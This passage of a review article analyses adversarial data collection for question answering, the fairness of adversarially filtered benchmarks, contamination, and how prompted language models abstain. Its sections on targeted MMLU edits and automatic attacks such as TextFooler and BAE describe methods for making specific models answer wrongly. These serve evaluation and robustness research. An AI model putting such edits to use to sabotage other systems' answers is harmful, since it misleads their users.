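Both studies found a large gain on DROP and a loss on SQuAD1.1. DROP's writers also worked against a model, so its questions probably resemble the adversarial training questions more than most datasets' questions do. On the nine datasets that only Kaushik and colleagues used, RoBERTa lost an average of 7.5 points when trained on questions that had fooled a model and 3.1 when trained on the random sample. If they had tested only on DROP and Natural Questions, the random sample would have looked better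 than ordinary data. When all the training questions had fooled BERT, one study found a small gain on Natural Questions and the other found a clear loss. One possible reason is that AdversarialQA screened its writers more closely.

The strength of the adversary probably matters too. Bartolo and colleagues' results on all three test sets get worse as the adversary improves from BiDAF to RoBERTa, and Kaushik and colleagues used no adversary as weak as BiDAF. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because BERT and ELECTRA were about equally strong adversaries, yet RoBERTa lost an average of 5.9 points on the 12 other datasets after training on questions that fooled BERT and only 2.3 after training on questions that fooled ELECTRA. A randomised study with one weak and one strong adversary would test the effect of strength properly.

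Mixing adversarial questions with ordinary ones reduces the harm, but less than Bartolo and colleagues' stable SQuAD1.1 scores might suggest. Kaushik and colleagues ran a similar test by adding each new set to the 23,100 Natural Questions examples, and also measured the effect on 12 other datasets. The table gives averages over those 12 datasets.

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions only | 20.2 | 46.6 |
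| + ordinary questions | 35.4 | 47.7 |
| + adversarial questions, random sample | 33.6 | 47.0 |
| + only those that fooled BERT | 29.3 | 42.2 |

On validation questions from the original Natural Questions data, all eight versions scored between 72 and 74, which agrees with Bartolo and colleagues' finding for SQuAD1.1. That stability hides a loss elsewhere for RoBERTa, whose average over the 12 datasets falls by more than 4 points when the fooling questions are added. (ELECTRA's published F1 scores for the same mixture match BERT's to the decimal on 11 of the 12 datasets, presumably because of a copying error, so the table omits it.)

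Adding the fooling questions raises BERT's average by 9 points, while adding the same number of ordinary questions raises it by 15. Without a control of equal size, the 9-point gain could easily be mistaken for evidence that adversarial data improve generalisation.

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* lacks this control. Adding AdversarialQA's 30,000 training questions to SQuAD1.1 raised RoBERTa's average score on six datasets from 49.2 to 53.3, and its score on Natural Questions from 40.5 to 54.4. Adding 30,000 ordinary questions might have produced equally large gains.

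### Twenty rounds of collection

Neither study retrained its models on the new questions and had writers try to fool them again, so the number of collection rounds can't explain why the two studies disagree. More rounds could still make adversarial data more useful. If the model learns from each batch, writers have to find new weaknesses, so the questions should gradually cover more of the task. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) tried this over three rounds. Its models became more robust with each round, and training on its data gave the best results at the time on existing tests.

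Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, extended the process to 20 rounds. They used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a passage implies a statement. To make so many rounds affordable, they used only ten paragraphs, from books on Project Gutenberg, and collected 550 statements per round in each of three ways:

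- **No model:** workers wrote statements without seeing a model.
- **Static model:** workers tried to fool a RoBERTa that stayed the same throughout.
- **Dynamic model:** workers tried to fool a RoBERTa that trained on all the statements collected so far after each round.

For one passage about Michael Faraday's family, a worker writing without a model wrote that "michael faraday's mother was named margaret". A worker writing against the dynamic model wrote, "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." Both statements follow from the passage, but the second requires counting relatives.

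The main test used about 980 statements that the researchers and five invited experts wrote about the same ten paragraphs, without a model. Ordinary data gave the best accuracy over the first four rounds, but adding more helped little after that. After 20 rounds, RoBERTa scored 84.4% when trained on the dynamic data. It made 26% fewer errors than with ordinary data, which implies a score of about 79% with ordinary data. The static data gave a score between these two, and people scored 93.2%. The adversarial sets were slightly smaller because more of their statements failed the label check, so quantity can't explain their advantage.

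The dynamic data also helped another model, ALBERT, but the gain over ordinary data shrank to 2.7 points. ALBERT reached 85.8% when trained on the dynamic data, 84.6% on the static data and 83.1% on ordinary data.

The statements became longer and more varied, and Wallace and colleagues report fewer annotation artifacts. A model given only the statement predicted the label correctly 75.4% of the time in the ordinary data and 69.7% in the dynamic data. Part of this difference comes from the balance of labels. Always choosing the more common label would score 58.5% on the ordinary data and 54.6% on the dynamic data, so the model's advantage over that baseline fell only from 17 points to 15.

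These results support collecting many rounds of data for passages that the model will see again, but they don't show that the model learned to read better in general. On two tests with other passages, HANS and part of MNLI, all three versions scored about the same as the RoBERTa model trained without any of the new statements. HANS consists of examples on which common shortcuts fail, so a model that had stopped using those shortcuts should have scored higher on it.

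The amount of data per passage also limits what Wallace and colleagues' experiment implies about Kaushik and colleagues' results. Wallace and colleagues had about 700 training examples per passage, compared with about three in Kaushik and colleagues' question answering study. Writers who don't have to fool a model may run out of new things to say about a passage long before those who do. With thousands of passages, ordinary data might keep improving the model for much longer. Adversarial examples also cost about twice as much, so a fair comparison would include twice as many ordinary examples.

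### Synthetic adversarial questions

Writing questions by machine is a cheaper way to get more of them. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* describes a method with four steps:

1. Take passages from SQuAD's training set.
2. Use a RoBERTa model to mark spans that would make likely answers.
3. Have BART, a model that generates text, write a question for each span after training on examples from SQuAD and AdversarialQA.
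4. Have six question answering models answer each question. Keep it if at least five give the intended answer, replace the answer if at least two agree on one, and otherwise discard the question.

A RoBERTa model trained only on unfiltered synthetic questions scored 25.2 on AdversarialQA's RoBERTa set. Filtering the questions with the best method, which also dropped unlikely answer spans, raised the score to 36.0 with fewer questions. Training on human-written questions from SQuAD and AdversarialQA gave 43.4.

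One experiment in the study tests whether BART can learn an adversarial style and reproduce it in new questions. BART learned from 10,000 questions, either from SQuAD or from the RoBERTa set, and then generated about 87,600 questions for the same passages and answers. A RoBERTa model trained on the SQuAD-style questions scored 69.2 on SQuAD1.1 and 13.9 on the RoBERTa set, while one trained on the adversarial-style questions scored 63.4 and 20.6. Like human-written adversarial questions, the synthetic ones therefore raised the score on the adversarial set but lowered it on SQuAD1.1. Some of the loss on SQuAD1.1 may come from invalid questions, since a manual check found 27 of 30 questions valid in the SQuAD style and 21 of 30 in the adversarial style.

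The final model was RoBERTa trained first on 314,811 filtered synthetic questions and then on the human-written data. This halved the rate at which people could fool it, and synthetic data improved results on nine of 12 datasets. Adding another 1.5 million questions about other Wikipedia passages raised the average on six of those datasets from 55.4 to 56.2, but people fooled that model with 12.3% of their questions, up from 8.8%. Only 30 and 32 people tested these two versions, so the difference may be chance.

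The benefit could come from the adversarial style, the number of questions or the agreement of six models on the answers. Training a model on an equal number of filtered questions in ordinary SQuAD style would separate the effect of style from the other two, but the final comparison doesn't include such a model.

### The limits of random assignment

Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned writers to work against a model or without one, so neither the choice of passages nor the kind of people who volunteer to fool a model can explain the lower scores on other datasets. This gives their main result a firmer basis than comparisons between existing datasets.

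Writers who faced a model also earned a bonus for beating it, and the ordinary group had no equivalent bonus, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the model's answers from the effect of the money. A fourth group that saw the answers but earned no bonus would help distinguish the two. The significance tests also don't show how much the results would change with other writers, because the ten training runs behind each score measure only the variation from fine-tuning.

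The main uncertainty is whether the results apply to current language models. The models in the randomised study had a few hundred million parameters, so 11,000 new questions could change their behaviour considerably. Current models are far larger, have trained on much more text, and often answer from instructions without fine-tuning on a question dataset. Training them on questions written against BERT may add little to what they have already learned.

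The older results give some reason to expect a different outcome, but they don't reliably predict one. BiDAF learned almost nothing from adversarial questions, BERT gained about 2 points on AdversarialQA from the random sample, and RoBERTa gained 9 from the same questions while losing less elsewhere. If that pattern continued, stronger models would gain more and lose less elsewhere. But BERT and RoBERTa differ mainly in their pretraining, and ELECTRA, which was slightly stronger than BERT as an opponent, gained only 3 points. A direct test would repeat the random assignment with a current model as the opponent, then train current models on equal amounts of each kind of data.

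## Studies of the tests themselves

Suppose that models A and B each fail 20 of 100 questions, with 5 failures in common, so both score 80%. If a researcher keeps only the 20 questions that A fails, A scores 0%, while B fails 5 and scores 75%. Keeping only the questions that B fails would reverse the result. The 75-point gap comes entirely from which model was used to select the questions.

Even a worse model can outscore A on the selected questions. Suppose that C fails 30 of the 100 questions, including 6 of the 20 that A fails. C then scores 70% on those 20 questions and A scores 0%, although A scores 10 points higher than C on the full set. This effect shrinks as the models' failures overlap more. If B failed the same 20 questions as A, both would score 0% on the selected questions.

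### Filtering with 18 adversary models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect on real models by running the same filter with 18 different adversary models. The filter, AFLite, removes questions that are easy to answer from the adversary model's representation of them, the list of numbers into which the model converts each question. It has four steps:

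1. Fine-tune the adversary model on a small part of the training data, then use it to convert all the other questions into numbers.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random sample of the converted training questions.
3. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of classifiers that answer it correctly. Classifiers that trained on a question don't count towards its score.
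4. Remove questions that score 0.75 or more. Repeat from step 2 until a round removes only a few training questions.

Phang and colleagues adapted the filter so that it never trained the classifiers on test questions. They applied it to two inference datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and Social IQA. They then fine-tuned all 18 models separately and tested each one on every filtered set.

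Stronger adversaries lowered the scores of almost all models. On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. On the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%. Guessing would score about 33%. The commonsense tests became harder too, but most models stayed well above chance.

Models dropped furthest in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model as the one under test. In that case, nearly every model fell several places and none rose, though the weakest had no room to fall. The tested copies were fine-tuned separately, so chance differences in one training run can't fully explain the drop. In AdversarialQA, newly trained copies of RoBERTa likewise failed most of the questions written against the original.

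Rankings also changed with the choice of adversary, even apart from this self-penalty. Strong adversaries greatly distorted the order on MNLI and SNLI. On the commonsense tests, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied. Some of this instability is probably due to chance. After strong filtering, all the MNLI scores fell between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model several places. The best five models were also within a point of each other on the full test. The self-penalty is better evidence of unfairness, because it went in the same direction for nearly every model.

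The filter also kept questions that people disagree about. Five people labelled each MNLI question, and the dataset included only questions on which at least three agreed. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full test but 73.2% on the questions left after filtering with the strongest adversary, not far above the 60% minimum. These questions could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which. Faulty labels would produce this pattern, as they may have done in AdversarialQA.

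### Human-written questions

Phang and colleagues also tested models on AdversarialQA and on ANLI, the dataset from *Adversarial NLI*. People wrote ANLI's examples to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the second and third. After training on ordinary inference data, about half of the models scored at chance on the first round. On the later rounds, most models except the largest DeBERTa ones scored at chance, and the large version of RoBERTa scored clearly below chance. A model that had learned nothing useful would score at chance, so a lower score suggests that the examples were chosen for that model's mistakes.

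Phang and colleagues found that all models scored lower on AdversarialQA as the adversary got stronger, and the adversary's own score seemed to fall more than the others. Only BERT and RoBERTa were both used as adversaries and tested, so they drew no strong conclusions about this. They recommend testing a wide range of models and never using the adversary's own score to measure how hard a dataset is.

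### Edits aimed at one model

Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) give more recent evidence that difficulty can be specific to a model in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*. They edited 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, to make one chosen model answer wrongly. The edits in the table come from BAE, a program that uses BERT to replace words. The columns show each model's accuracy.

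| Edits aimed at | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model (original questions) | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 47% | 68% | 64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 69% | 53% |

Each model lost 12 to 22 points when the edits targeted it and 5 to 9 points when they targeted another model. Edits aimed at Qwen2 moved it from first place to second, 8 points behind Llama.

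In another experiment, the program accepted an edit only if the target model answered wrongly and the other two answered correctly. Mistral's score then fell to 46%, while Qwen2's stayed at 74% and Llama's rose to 71%. The scores of Qwen2 and Llama suggest that most of the edited questions still had the same answer. However, the experiment covers only three fairly small models, and some of the larger drops reported with this rule come from a single subject, college chemistry.

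### Does selecting failures make a test valid?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that selecting a model's failures makes a test hard without making it valid. They consider a test valid if a much higher score is strong evidence that a model is better at the task. They give two main reasons why selection doesn't achieve this:

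- **Different errors.** A model can do well by making different errors from the adversary instead of fewer. Developers could even encourage this by pretraining on different text.
- **Missing skills.** Selection removes questions about whatever the adversary already does well, so the test may not notice if a later model lacks those skills.

The first reason follows from the arithmetic of the opening example, where C scores higher than A even though C is the worse model. Phang and colleagues' results suggest that real models differ enough in their failures for this to matter. Bowman and Dahl give no example of developers deliberately exploiting the effect.

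There is also some evidence for the second reason. In AdversarialQA, comparisons were much rarer in questions written against BERT than in those written against BiDAF. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, the questions that fooled BERT asked for dates less often than ordinary questions did. Questions testing these skills became rarer but did not disappear, and testing models on an ordinary dataset as well would cover most of the gap.

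Bowman and Dahl propose larger and more carefully checked tests built without an adversary. They acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing produces many easy, repetitive questions, and they know of no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad task that meets all their criteria. Easy questions make a test expensive because strong models differ on few of them, so more questions are needed to tell the models apart. They estimate that distinguishing 98% from 98.1% accuracy takes about 100 times as many questions as distinguishing 80% from 81%.

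That estimate looks too high. The sampling error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Detecting a difference of 0.1 points instead of 1 point would by itself require 100 times as many questions. But the variance per question, p(1 − p), also falls from 0.16 to about 0.02, so about 12 times as many would be enough. Label errors may be the bigger obstacle, since a test with several percent of its labels wrong, like SQuAD2.0, can't reliably measure a difference of 0.1 points.

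### The case for repeated collection

In *Dynabench* (2021), Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues defend adversarial collection against much the same objections. Dynabench is a web platform where people try to fool a current model and others check the examples that succeed. Developers can train better models on these examples, and people then try to fool the new models in the next round. Kiela and colleagues argue that fixed tests soon become too easy, and that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems in critical uses.

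To make a test less dependent on one model, they suggest using several models with different designs as opponents. This makes the test fairer only between those models. In the opening example, a test made of the 35 questions that either A or B fails would give both of them 43%. But C would score about 70% if it failed 30% of these questions, as it does overall, so the weakest of the three would still score highest. Kiela and colleagues accept that they can't account for future models, but argue that a group of good models is a reasonable approximation. They also saw little sign of a problem in ANLI, but Phang and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa scored below chance on two of its rounds is evidence against this.

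Another risk is that people writing test examples focus on the latest weakness while models forget what they learned earlier. Kiela and colleagues propose testing models on every round of examples and on good fixed datasets. This also addresses most of Bowman and Dahl's worry that the tests leave out some skills.

The evidence on whether repeated rounds of data collection and training keep improving models is mixed. Wallace and colleagues found that people fooled their model less often as it was updated over 20 rounds, while the rate stayed about the same for a model that never changed. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* that in a simplified version of this process, performance improves at first but can stall after three rounds. Wallace and colleagues' models, however, improved well beyond the third round. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt also showed that a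 more complex arrangement of collection and training guarantees more progress.

Whether adversarial datasets are worth their extra cost is harder to judge. Kiela and colleagues put the price of a checked ANLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. They suggest that adversarial datasets may last long enough to justify the difference, but within two years the BiDAF part of AdversarialQA was nearly useless for separating models from people.

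Dynabench also offers a measure that avoids the selection problem, the validated error rate. This is the number of model errors confirmed by people divided by the number of all examples that people wrote, including those the model got right. For question answering, the rate was 33.7%. The rate still depends on the writers' skill and effort, so a fair comparison between models needs writers to be randomly assigned, as in the RoBERTa experiment with synthetic questions. Bowman and Dahl support a similar approach, with occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to write valid questions that defeat each system. The two sides therefore disagree less about letting people attack models than about using the successful attacks to test other models.

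### CheckLists and contrast sets

CheckLists and contrast sets can reveal weaknesses without keeping only the questions that a particular model fails. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) used both in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* to test whether newer and larger models still had older problems.

A CheckList is a collection of small tests, each aimed at one ability that a task requires, such as handling negation or the order of events. It uses three types of test:

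- **Minimum functionality:** the model answers very simple questions. For example, a passage might say that Anna is taller than Ben and ask who is shorter.
- **Invariance:** a small edit, such as a typo, should leave the model's answer unchanged.
- **Directional expectation:** an edit that changes the right answer should also change the model's answer.

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, to recognise whether two questions ask the same thing. All scored above 89% on the ordinary test, but the lowest CheckList score was 51%. Every model scored 95% or lower on more than half of the 53 small tests, and on seven of them no model exceeded 60%. Models trained on SQuAD also did worse on a CheckList than on the ordinary test. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off while problems remained.

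These failures are easier to interpret than a single low score because each small test targets a specific ability. But they could still reflect distribution shift. Gupta and colleagues did not test how many of the failures would disappear if the models were first trained on a few other CheckList examples.

A contrast set consists of an ordinary test question and slightly edited versions of it, usually with different answers. A model's consistency is the share of sets in which it answers every question correctly. A model that uses a shortcut may answer the original correctly but will usually miss at least one of the edited versions. SQuAD2.0's crowdworkers made similar edits when they turned answerable questions into unanswerable ones, but the dataset scores each question separately.

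Gupta and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5 on ten contrast datasets and found that its consistency was well below its score on the original questions. Prompting it to reason step by step did not raise consistency on any dataset. Flan-T5 had been trained on the original versions of all but one of these datasets, so unfamiliar question formats can't explain most of the failures.

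Part of the gap between accuracy and consistency arises because consistency requires a model to answer every version of a question correctly. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each version correctly, and its errors are independent, its consistency is 0.9² = 81% for sets of two and 0.9⁴ = 66% for sets of four. Comparing its accuracy on the original and edited questions would show whether the edited ones are harder. On the contrast set for BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, the best fine-tuned model scored 79.3%, about 10 points below its ordinary accuracy, so those edited questions probably were harder.

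Newer models do much better on some older tests. Sixteen models averaged 36.4 F1 under Jia and Liang's AddSent attack in 2017, while the best model in Gupta and colleagues' study scored 84.1 under the same attack, about 10 points below its score on ordinary questions. Gupta and colleagues also found 14 pairings of training and test data in which at least one model scored above 90% on data like its training data and lost no more than 3 points on the new data. None of these pairings involved reading comprehension, where models still lost more.

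### Checking automatic attacks

Gupta and colleagues also examined automatic attacks, which are programs that edit words or characters until a model changes its answer. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of correctly answered examples for which the program finds such an edit. The rate doesn't account for whether the edit also changed the right answer, or whether a simple filter could detect it.

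They therefore counted an attack as successful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's answer changes from right to wrong.
2. The correct answer stays the same, according to GPT-4.
3. A detector fails to recognise the edited text as an attack.

The detector was a small BERT model trained on ordinary examples and examples edited by TextFooler. TextFooler succeeded against one GPT-2 model on 94.9% of MNLI examples by the usual measure, but on only 6% by the stricter one. Three of the five attack programs changed the correct answer on about 40% of MNLI examples, and BAE did so even more often.

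The fall to 6% comes from a test that favoured the defence, because the detector had been trained on TextFooler's edits. On MNLI, it caught 40% to 84% of the successful attacks from other programs, except BAE, whose attacks it missed more often. The attacks also stopped once they fooled the main model, so none was adjusted to avoid the detector. GPT-4's judgements had an estimated error of 10% to 20%, and each attack was tested on only 100 examples per dataset.

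These results concern automatic edits to inference examples and news articles. They raise doubts about TextFooler's success on CODAH, where nobody checked how often its edits also changed which ending was correct. They don't undermine tests with human-written questions, such as AdversarialQA.

### Test questions in training data

Some models have trained on public test questions, as Flan-T5 did on CODAH's, a problem that researchers call contamination. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched for 24 benchmarks in large collections of web text, including three crawls of the internet from early 2025. They split each test entry into overlapping 50-character strings and calculated the share that appeared somewhere in a collection:

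η = strings found / all strings

An entry counted as clean if η was below 20%, dirty if it was at least 80%, and suspicious in between. Up to 40% of the SQuAD entries were contaminated.

For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages, not the questions, so this figure does not mean that 40% of SQuAD's questions and answers have leaked. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which many websites copy, so a model could have been trained on a passage without the question about it. The figure is relevant to SQuAD2.0 and AdversarialQA because they reuse SQuAD1.1's passages. A model that learned the facts in a passage during training may answer from memory, which would make the test a poorer measure of reading.

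The search can also miss contamination because, as *BenchMarker* (2026) notes, exact matching overlooks reworded questions. *BenchMarker* searches the web instead, assuming that a question available online is probably in at least one model's training data. This catches more reworded questions but can't show that any particular model trained on them.

No comparable measurement appears to exist for the questions in AdversarialQA or CODAH. When a model's training data are unknown, one way to estimate the effect is to write new questions by the original procedure and compare scores on the old and new sets, as the Berkeley researchers did for SQuAD1.1. If models scored much lower on the new questions but people did not, that would suggest the models had memorised the old ones.

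### Measuring how adversarial tests age

A test can also lose its value because models improve, even if they have never seen its questions. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, introduced AdvScore to measure how much harder a test is for models than for people. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a skill β for each person or model, and a difficulty θ and a discrimination γ for each question. The chance of a correct answer is

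P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

Someone whose skill equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A high γ means that this chance rises steeply with skill. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is hard, but people who know more are more likely to get it right. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state, so skill helps less and γ is low.

The score for each question is

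AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is a skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's, δ measures disagreement among human experts, and κ measures how well the question separates levels of skill. A positive score means the question is easier for people than for models. Disagreement lowers a positive score, so a question that fools models scores lower if it is ambiguous.

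Sung and colleagues used AdvScore to compare four adversarial datasets on models from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe, a set of trivia questions, had the highest score at first but fell to 0.13 by 2024. FM2, a fact-checking test, and Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require two facts, have had negative scores since 2022, which means models now do better on them than people. Sung and colleagues' own dataset, AdvQA, declined least and had the highest score in 2024, at 0.31. The comparison favours AdvQA because the researchers also used AdvScore to reward its question writers.

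The comparison did not include SQuAD2.0, CODAH or AdversarialQA. Applying AdvScore to them would require average human scores, each person's answers to individual questions, and current models' answers to the same questions.

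## Evaluations of current language models

BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA had to be trained on question answering data before they could be tested on these datasets. General language models, such as those behind chatbots, can be tested without this training. They are given a prompt, usually containing an instruction, the passage and the question, and they generate the answer as ordinary text. Their scores therefore also depend on the wording of the instruction.

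### From fine-tuning to prompting

Unlike a fine-tuned SQuAD2.0 system, a prompted model has no fixed threshold for abstaining. How readily it abstains depends on its training and on the prompt. A model told only to answer may do so even when the passage doesn't contain the answer, but it may abstain on the same question if the prompt allows "I don't know".

A low score may also result from a prompt that did not make clear that abstaining was acceptable. Researchers can check this by changing the instruction and keeping the questions the same. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) points out that such comparisons must separate a change in ability from a shift in the decision threshold, which only reduces one type of error while increasing another.

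Distribution shift is harder to establish, because outsiders rarely know all of a commercial model's training data, and SQuAD2.0's questions have been public since 2018.

A single prompt also covers only a few of the ways people might ask a question. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) reports over 50% inconsistency in models' results across prompts on benchmarks such as Med-HALT.

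### Permission to abstain

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, tested how the instruction affects results on SQuAD2.0. They gave three models from 2022 and early 2023 the whole development set, which has about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They prompted each model for an answer with and without a hint about what to reply if the passage didn't contain the answer.

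The F1 in the first two columns below measures how well the model abstains. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were right, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. The last two columns show the usual SQuAD2.0 F1, which measures word overlap.

| Model | Abstention F1, plain prompt | With hint | SQuAD2.0 F1, plain prompt | With hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
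| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 37.3 | 91.5 | 58.6 | 89.6 |
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion | 46.3 | 92.3 | 62.3 | 90.5 |
| OPT-IML, 30 billion | 43.9 | 85.4 | 60.6 | 83.5 |

With the plain prompt, all three models had a lower abstention F1 than a system that always abstained, which would score about 67. The hint raised their scores by 41 to 54 points without further training, but F1 on answerable questions fell by an average of 8.3% across SQuAD2.0 and two other datasets. If the hint had only made the models more cautious, regardless of the passage, they would have lost about as much on answerable questions as they gained on unanswerable ones. Most of the failure with the plain prompt was therefore due to the instruction.

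Examples in the prompt can instead make a model worse at abstaining. When Slobodkin and colleagues gave OPT-IML two examples that both had answers, its abstention F1 fell from 43.9 to 10.0, apparently because the model followed the pattern of always answering. When one of the two examples was unanswerable and the prompt included the hint, its F1 was 79.3.

The high SQuAD2.0 scores may partly reflect training on similar data. With the hint, Flan-T5's abstention F1 was 85.6 on Natural Questions and 74.7 on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. Slobodkin and colleagues suggest that models trained mainly on datasets like SQuAD may do worse on the other two because of distribution shift, though MuSiQue is also more complex.

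Prompts also affect how well models abstain on questions without a passage. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 1,032 questions with no definite answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe, and 2,337 similar ones that have answers. Adding instructions and examples improved the abstention F1 of davinci, a GPT-3 model from 2020, by 28%. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 75.5 and two volunteers scored 84.9, but both figures come from samples of only 100 questions. Yin and colleagues wanted questions that nobody can answer, because SQuAD2.0's unanswerable questions might have answers outside their passages.

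### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, carried out a much broader evaluation, with 20 datasets and 20 language models. They searched the research literature, drew up a shortlist of 82 datasets and kept those in which abstaining is the right response to at least some questions. They also made three datasets themselves by deleting the background from maths and science questions. The benchmark covers six situations:

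- **Unknown answer:** "Which country will host 2050 Olympics?"
- **False premise:** a question asks when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.
- **Stale information:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective question:** a user asks who the most innovative living inventor is.
- **Underspecified context:** the passage or problem lacks a necessary fact.
- **Underspecified intent:** a user asks when "we" last missed a basketball tournament, without naming a team.

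SQuAD2.0 is one of the datasets with underspecified context. Its prompt tells the model to respond "using only information given in the context" but does not mention abstaining. In one example, the passage lists the University of Chicago's events in January and May, and the question asks about February. Qwen2.5 32B correctly replied that the passage mentions no such event.

Models can phrase an abstention in many ways, so Kirichenko and colleagues used another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a judge to classify each response, given the question, as an abstention or not. Besides "I don't know", requests for clarification, corrections of a false premise and answers with enough caveats counted as abstentions. To check the judge, the researchers labelled 300 responses by hand, used half to refine the method and tested it on the rest. It agreed with their labels 88% of the time and found 83%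 of the real abstentions.

The judge misses some abstentions, so careful models may be better than their scores suggest. Scores could also be too high, because the judge's prompt includes the label for whether the model should have abstained. The prompt warns that this label may be unreliable, but the judge could still lean towards the label in doubtful cases.

The main measure is abstention recall. Precision also matters, because a model that always abstained would have 100% recall. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets, so these models rarely abstained without reason.

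Qwen2.5 32B (September 2024) had the highest average recall over all datasets, at 71%. GPT-4o (October 2024 version) scored 69%, Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) 67%, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) 66%, Mistral 7B v0.3 (May 2024) 63% and OLMo 7B (July 2024) 54%. The benchmark's newest models date from early 2025, so these results don't measure how well models released in 2026 abstain.

They can't substitute for SQuAD2.0 scores either. Kirichenko and colleagues chart the SQuAD2.0 results but don't give the figures in the text. Recall on individual datasets ranged from nearly perfect on a BIG-Bench set with only 23 unanswerable questions to close to zero on MediQ, whose medical questions lack the patient's details.

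### Does scale help?

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that making models larger has almost no effect on abstention. They base this on the Llama 3.1 Instruct series of July 2024, which has versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Their results for Tülu 3, a November 2024 series that other researchers trained from Llama 3.1, suggest a different conclusion. The table shows average recall.

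| Series and training stage | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, pretraining only | 44% | 49% | |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 66% | 64% | 68% |
| Tülu 3, after training on example responses | 43% | 57% | |
| Tülu 3, after training on preferences | 53% | 67% | |
| Tülu 3, after rewards for checkable answers | 51% | 66% | |

The larger Tülu 3 model is 14 or 15 points ahead at every stage. Size may matter less for Llama 3.1 Instruct because its training already taught the smallest version to abstain fairly often. The benefit of scale seems to depend on how developers train a model after pretraining.

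The averages also don't show that Tülu 3's training lowered recall on questions with underspecified context, like SQuAD2.0's, while improving it in most other situations. The decline included a sharp drop at the first stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few examples of this kind. If so, the decline is a case of distribution shift. Adding such examples to the training data would test this explanation.

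### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were made from, so that differences in architecture and pretraining could not explain the results. The figures are again averages over the benchmark.

| Model | Released | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
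|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | December 2024 | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | January 2025 | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | September 2024 | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | February 2025 | 80% | 43% |

The paper's headline figure of 24% appears to mean percentage points, since it matches the average of the 20- and 28-point drops. In relative terms, the reasoning models' recall was about a third lower than their counterparts'. They also did worse on maths and science, where reasoning training should help most.

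One problem is to find how fast the top of a sliding ladder is moving, but it omits the ladder's length and the speed of its base. s1.1's reasoning contains several statements that the length is missing. It also includes attempts with a few possible lengths and the idea of working backwards from the answer options. The final response gives one of those options without any caveat.

The test procedure may have contributed to such failures. After about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the software ended the reasoning and made the model respond. For s1.1, it also added the words "Final Answer:", a cue to answer more than to abstain. But this can't explain the whole effect, because on two of the maths datasets DeepSeek's model often stopped reasoning by itself within 512 tokens, and its recall still fell.

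Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its recall stayed the same or fell. On science questions, o1's recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, while effort made little difference on two maths datasets.

There is good evidence that reasoning training reduced abstention in two models, both made by further training an existing model. The evidence is weaker for reasoning models as a group. OpenAI's o1 had about the same recall as Llama 3.3, and the stage of Tülu 3's training that rewards verifiably correct answers lowered recall by only 1 or 2 points. The method of reasoning training may affect abstention more than whether a model receives such training at all.

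### The system prompt

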